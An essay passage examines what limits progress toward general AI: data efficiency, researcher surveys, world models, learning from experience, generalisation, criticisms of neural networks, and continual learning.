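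Robots that did useful work could collect their own data, but they need a lot of data before they can do useful work. The company Physical Intelligence is trying to start this cycle at a chocolate factory. Data from such places tends to be repetitive, which makes each additional hour of it less useful.

### Driving

Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He adds that even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

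The figures for Waymo support this only if simulated driving counts. By 2019, according to Construction Physics, Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation. At an assumed 30 miles an hour:

| Waymo's experience by 2019 | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake (93,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real roads | 333,000 | 17,000 times | 3.6 times |
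| Simulation | 333 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

How inefficient self-driving cars look depends almost entirely on what we count as a teenager's training. Watching the world for 16 years surely helps with driving, but most of those hours have little to do with it. The cars must also meet a higher standard, because a company wants them to be much safer than a new driver. Waymo could add simulated miles by buying computing power, so the number of human drivers did not limit its practice the way the number of operators limits teleoperation.

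### Paying for training once

An inefficient learner can still be useful, because a developer can train a model once and then run many copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If DeepSeek-V3 had ten million users, its 14.8 trillion training tokens would come to about 1.5 million per user, less than 1% of what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

Suppose a model needs *r* times as much training data as a person to learn a job, and each unit of data costs the same for both. Because the trained model can be copied, its data costs less than training people once the copies do the work of more than *r* people. If *r* is 10,000, the model could easily pass that threshold in bookkeeping, but it could not in a job that only 50 people do.

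Patel thinks this argument works for much office work, because many people do the same tasks and developers can train on them in advance. It also works for driving, since one model can drive every car in a fleet. It could work for folding laundry if somebody paid for the demonstrations. In each case, the task varies little between users, and developers can collect or simulate enough examples.

Copying works less well when the examples don't exist yet or soon go out of date. A new employee has to learn one company's customers and habits, and a scientist in a new field works on problems that nobody has solved. Patel argues that even software engineers regularly meet problems very different from anything in the training data. General AI, as defined here, includes tasks that nobody trained the system for, so copying can make a model very valuable without making it general.

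Inefficient learners might still help researchers find a more efficient way to learn. Qiushi Engine's work on BabyLM is an early example, but its lead over the nearest competitor was only 0.45 points.

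## What researchers say the limiting factor is

Most researchers who answer surveys doubt that larger versions of current systems will become general AI. They disagree about what is missing, and surveys reveal little about that disagreement because their questions are usually about whether or when general AI will arrive.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that surveyed its members for a March 2025 report. Of those who answered, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

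AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, compared with 19% for corporate research. Respondents could skip topics. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on general AI, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. TechSpot and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both reported it as 76% of all 475.

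Live Science also narrowed the question to language models, and TechSpot narrowed it to adding computing power and data. The original wording covered all current approaches, and respondents may have differed on whether those included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was very new at the time.

We also can't tell from the 76% figure what is missing, because someone who thinks AI needs better data would give the same answer as someone who thinks it needs a new theory. The report's panel of 24 researchers identified more specific problems, none of which is a shortage of labeled data. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, they found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack a structured memory of past events, and are weak at causal reasoning.

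### Surveys published in 2026

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. This looks less sceptical than the AAAI result, but the samples and questions are too different to show a trend. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile, since 23 people said that AGI already existed but only 20 said that current methods were enough to reach it.

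A much larger survey shows how much the wording matters. AI Impacts, a research group, sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. It is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

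The closest thing to a survey about limits is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews on whether AI can automate AI research. Possible constraints come up in 16 transcripts, with compute mentioned in 11 and data in 5. One participant said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Another named human working time, which would stop being a constraint once AI systems could do the research alone. Participants who mentioned a limit did not necessarily consider it the main one, and automating AI research is a narrower goal than general AI.

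These surveys are weak evidence that general AI needs a breakthrough. They show which views are common among the people who reply, but not how progress would respond to ten times more of one input. AI experts' forecasts were also too low over a recent 18-month period, while company leaders' were slightly too high, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. People who underestimate current methods may well overestimate the need for new ones, although predicting speed is different from identifying a bottleneck.

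### Models of the physical world

In 2021, LeCun said the limiting factor was reliance on labeled data, but he now thinks it is reliance on language models. In early 2025, while still at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since founded a company to build models of the physical world, which he thinks language models lack.

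A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and a possible action. A robot could try several actions in the model, compare the predicted results with its goal, and carry out only the best one. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a position paper, covered by The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, that language models are good at deduction and at generalising from examples, but fail at inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. A system with a world model could test such a cause by predicting what would have happened otherwise.

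Video alone may not be enough to build a world model. According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, a system that only watches typically learns correlations, and acting would let it test what causes what. This is a reason to train world models on actions as well as video.

If LeCun is right, a robot with a world model should learn a new physical job from far fewer demonstrations than a robot whose controller was built from a language model, given the same compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests a broader test of current designs: they may be inadequate if performance levels off or stays brittle despite massive increases in compute. That result would show that something was missing, but it wouldn't establish that the missing part was a world model.

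### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo papers, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. They argue that imitation limits AI systems because human data can't contain what nobody has discovered, whereas a system that acts and observes the results gets new data as it improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar "abstraction barrier", where systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. But it adds that even if individual systems stopped near human level, many fast copies working together might go far beyond it.

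AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Sutton and Silver's view. A later DeepMind program, AlphaStar, fits it less well because it needed human examples to get started. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players act in real time and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. The computer scientist Jérémie Sublime explains in *The AI Race* (2024) that the game has too many possibilities for a program to learn from self-play alone, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on human games. After playing against itself, AlphaStar used strategies that top players had never seen, so the human examples did not limit it to human strategies.

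A direct test would train two copies of a system, one starting from human records and the other from scratch, until both stopped improving. In Go, the copy that started from scratch became stronger. A language model that started from scratch would have no successes to learn from, but researchers can still test whether reinforcement learning lets a pre-trained model achieve results that no person has.

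### New ideas or more data

Ilya Sutskever and Andrew Ho, who both worked at OpenAI, think that models generalise poorly. Sutskever wants a better way for models to learn, while Ho wants more data.

Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and the next five years were an age of scaling. He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them, while now computers are large and there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

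Sutskever compares two students to explain the problem with generalisation. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and is likely to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student, and developers may make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble benchmarks. People also learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution had no chance to prepare them for either. Sutskever concludes that people have a better method of learning, which researchers could find. He allows that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make finding it harder.

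Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best methods show their full value only at large scale, which supports his objection. Sutskever agreed about the Transformer, but said that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, had enough compute to prove its ideas. SSI has less money than its rivals, so this view suits its interests.

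In a later clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), Ilya Sutskever said that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing. He had told Reuters in 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pre-training is only one part of development, and much of the progress in 2025 came from post-training. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that larger datasets won't produce AGI because the field lacks the right theory.

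If a small company found a method that the largest developers then adopted, that would support Sutskever's view. But developers may be able to use compute to generate ideas. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI systems do more of the research, a shortage of ideas becomes partly a shortage of compute to run those systems.

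Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, argued in July 2026 that existing datasets barely cover most economically important skills, according to The Decoder. He also argued that AI developers will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years, over 12 times what OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on experts and environments in 2030. Ho sells this kind of data, so he would benefit if developers believed him. His first products are for everyday laboratory work and for bioinformatics, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time.

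Ho also raises a problem that affects his own business, which is that a record of an expert doing a job shows one good way to do it, but not whether other choices would have turned out better or worse. More records therefore won't be enough unless someone also finds a way to score the alternatives.

Many developers still rely on variety in the training tasks. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that keep adding new RL environments. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra partly to reinforcement learning, which shows that it invested there, but we can't tell from this how far the training carries over to other tasks. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher whom The Decoder also quotes, thinks that such training is making models more specialised, because clear rewards exist mainly in fields like programming. He is only about 40% confident of this.

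A developer could help separate these views by training one copy of a model on 20 kinds of work and another on 200, with the same compute, then testing both on a kind of work that neither was trained on. If the second copy did much better, that would support the bet on variety. If both failed until they received data on the new work, Ho would be right that each field needs its own data. Sutskever's view implies that a better learning method would let even the first copy succeed.

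### Does the problem lie in neural networks?

Sublime thinks that neural networks are a poor basis for general AI, however they learn. He pictures all the problems in a field as a line. Training examples cover part of it, and a well-trained network can handle a somewhat longer part. This is true whether the examples come with answers, with rewards or with neither. For general AI, the line is probably infinite, so no training set will cover much of it.

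However, a person's experience is finite too, so an infinite range of problems can't by itself rule out a general learner. Sublime's mathematics also has a problem, because it implies that no network could generalise at all. He defines a quantity *L* that is positive when a network can handle more than it was trained on. He then states that *L* never falls as the training set grows and that it approaches zero as the set becomes infinite, so *L* can never be positive.

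His more specific claims can be checked against other systems:

| Sublime's claim | What other systems show |
|---|---|
| Changing the input or output layer means training again from scratch | Researchers froze DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 and trained only small new classifiers. V-JEPA 2 also moved from short, low-resolution clips to longer, sharper ones during training |
| Layers trained for one kind of image may not suit another | DINOv3 trained on web pictures classified satellite images about as well as a version trained on satellite images |
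| Fixed outputs make it impossible for a network to connect to systems it wasn't meant to use | Language models can write commands for software. One that practised in a simulated computer shop also improved at using other software |
| The training objective must be differentiable, which limits the possible tasks | GRPO learns from a program's pass/fail marks. Only the model's own probabilities have to be differentiable |

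The claim about fixed inputs is true in a weaker form. A model that has never processed touch needs new layers and some extra training before it can use a touch sensor, but it doesn't have to be trained again from scratch.

Sublime also says that neural networks can't handle symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. Jones reports in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that the vast majority of AAAI members thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. But developers can combine neural networks with symbolic methods, as DeepMind did when it paired AlphaGo's networks with a search that follows the rules of Go exactly.

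One of Sublime's requirements for general AI is a memory of past problems and solutions, so that a system doesn't keep making the same mistakes. Supporters of learning during use want this too.

### Learning during use

Language models lose everything they learned in a conversation, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a form of amnesia. Continual learning would let a model keep what it learns on the job.

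According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Sutskever agreed that it is important. He argues that even a person isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. By this standard, a general system needs to be able to learn any job, but doesn't need to know them all in advance.

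*Continual Learning* cites a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI systems with people across the range of human mental abilities. Systems at the time had made real progress on many of these abilities, but essentially none on storing long-term memories.

Saved notes can help, but they take up space in the model's limited input and leave its skills unchanged. Updating the parameters could make the learning permanent, but it could also damage older skills, as happened when programs that had learned one Atari game were trained on another. A model learning at work also often has no label or verifiable reward to learn from.

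Sutskever proposes making up for the missing reward with a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is doing without a teacher. DeepSeek had found such estimates hard to make for long solutions, but Sutskever expects them to work. He adds that a system could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly, so the main benefit would be to save computation.

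Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

A company could test whether learning during use is a bottleneck by giving the same job to a new employee, a model that updates its parameters, and a frozen copy of the model that can only keep notes. Patel thinks a new hire at SSI is probably useful within six months, so the trial could reasonably last that long. If the frozen copy did as well as the others on new tasks at the end, notes would be enough.

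### Who names which limit

| Suggested limit | Who names it |
|---|---|
| Labels | LeCun and Misra in 2021; AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy, for the cost of human feedback |
| Data | Ho; 5 of the interviews on automating AI research |
| Compute | 11 of the same interviews |
| Ideas, including new designs and training methods | Sutskever; LeCun; Sutton and Silver; Sublime; *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I* |
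| Learning during use | Patel; Sutskever; *Continual Learning* |

Almost none of these researchers still name labels, in the narrow sense of a correct answer supplied for every example, as the limiting factor. The AAAI chapter comes closest, calling the cost of employing thousands of people to evaluate models' answers a major bottleneck, but most of that work is judging what a model has written. Ho's position is the nearest modern equivalent of the old argument, because experts will probably have to produce or check much of the data he wants developers to buy.
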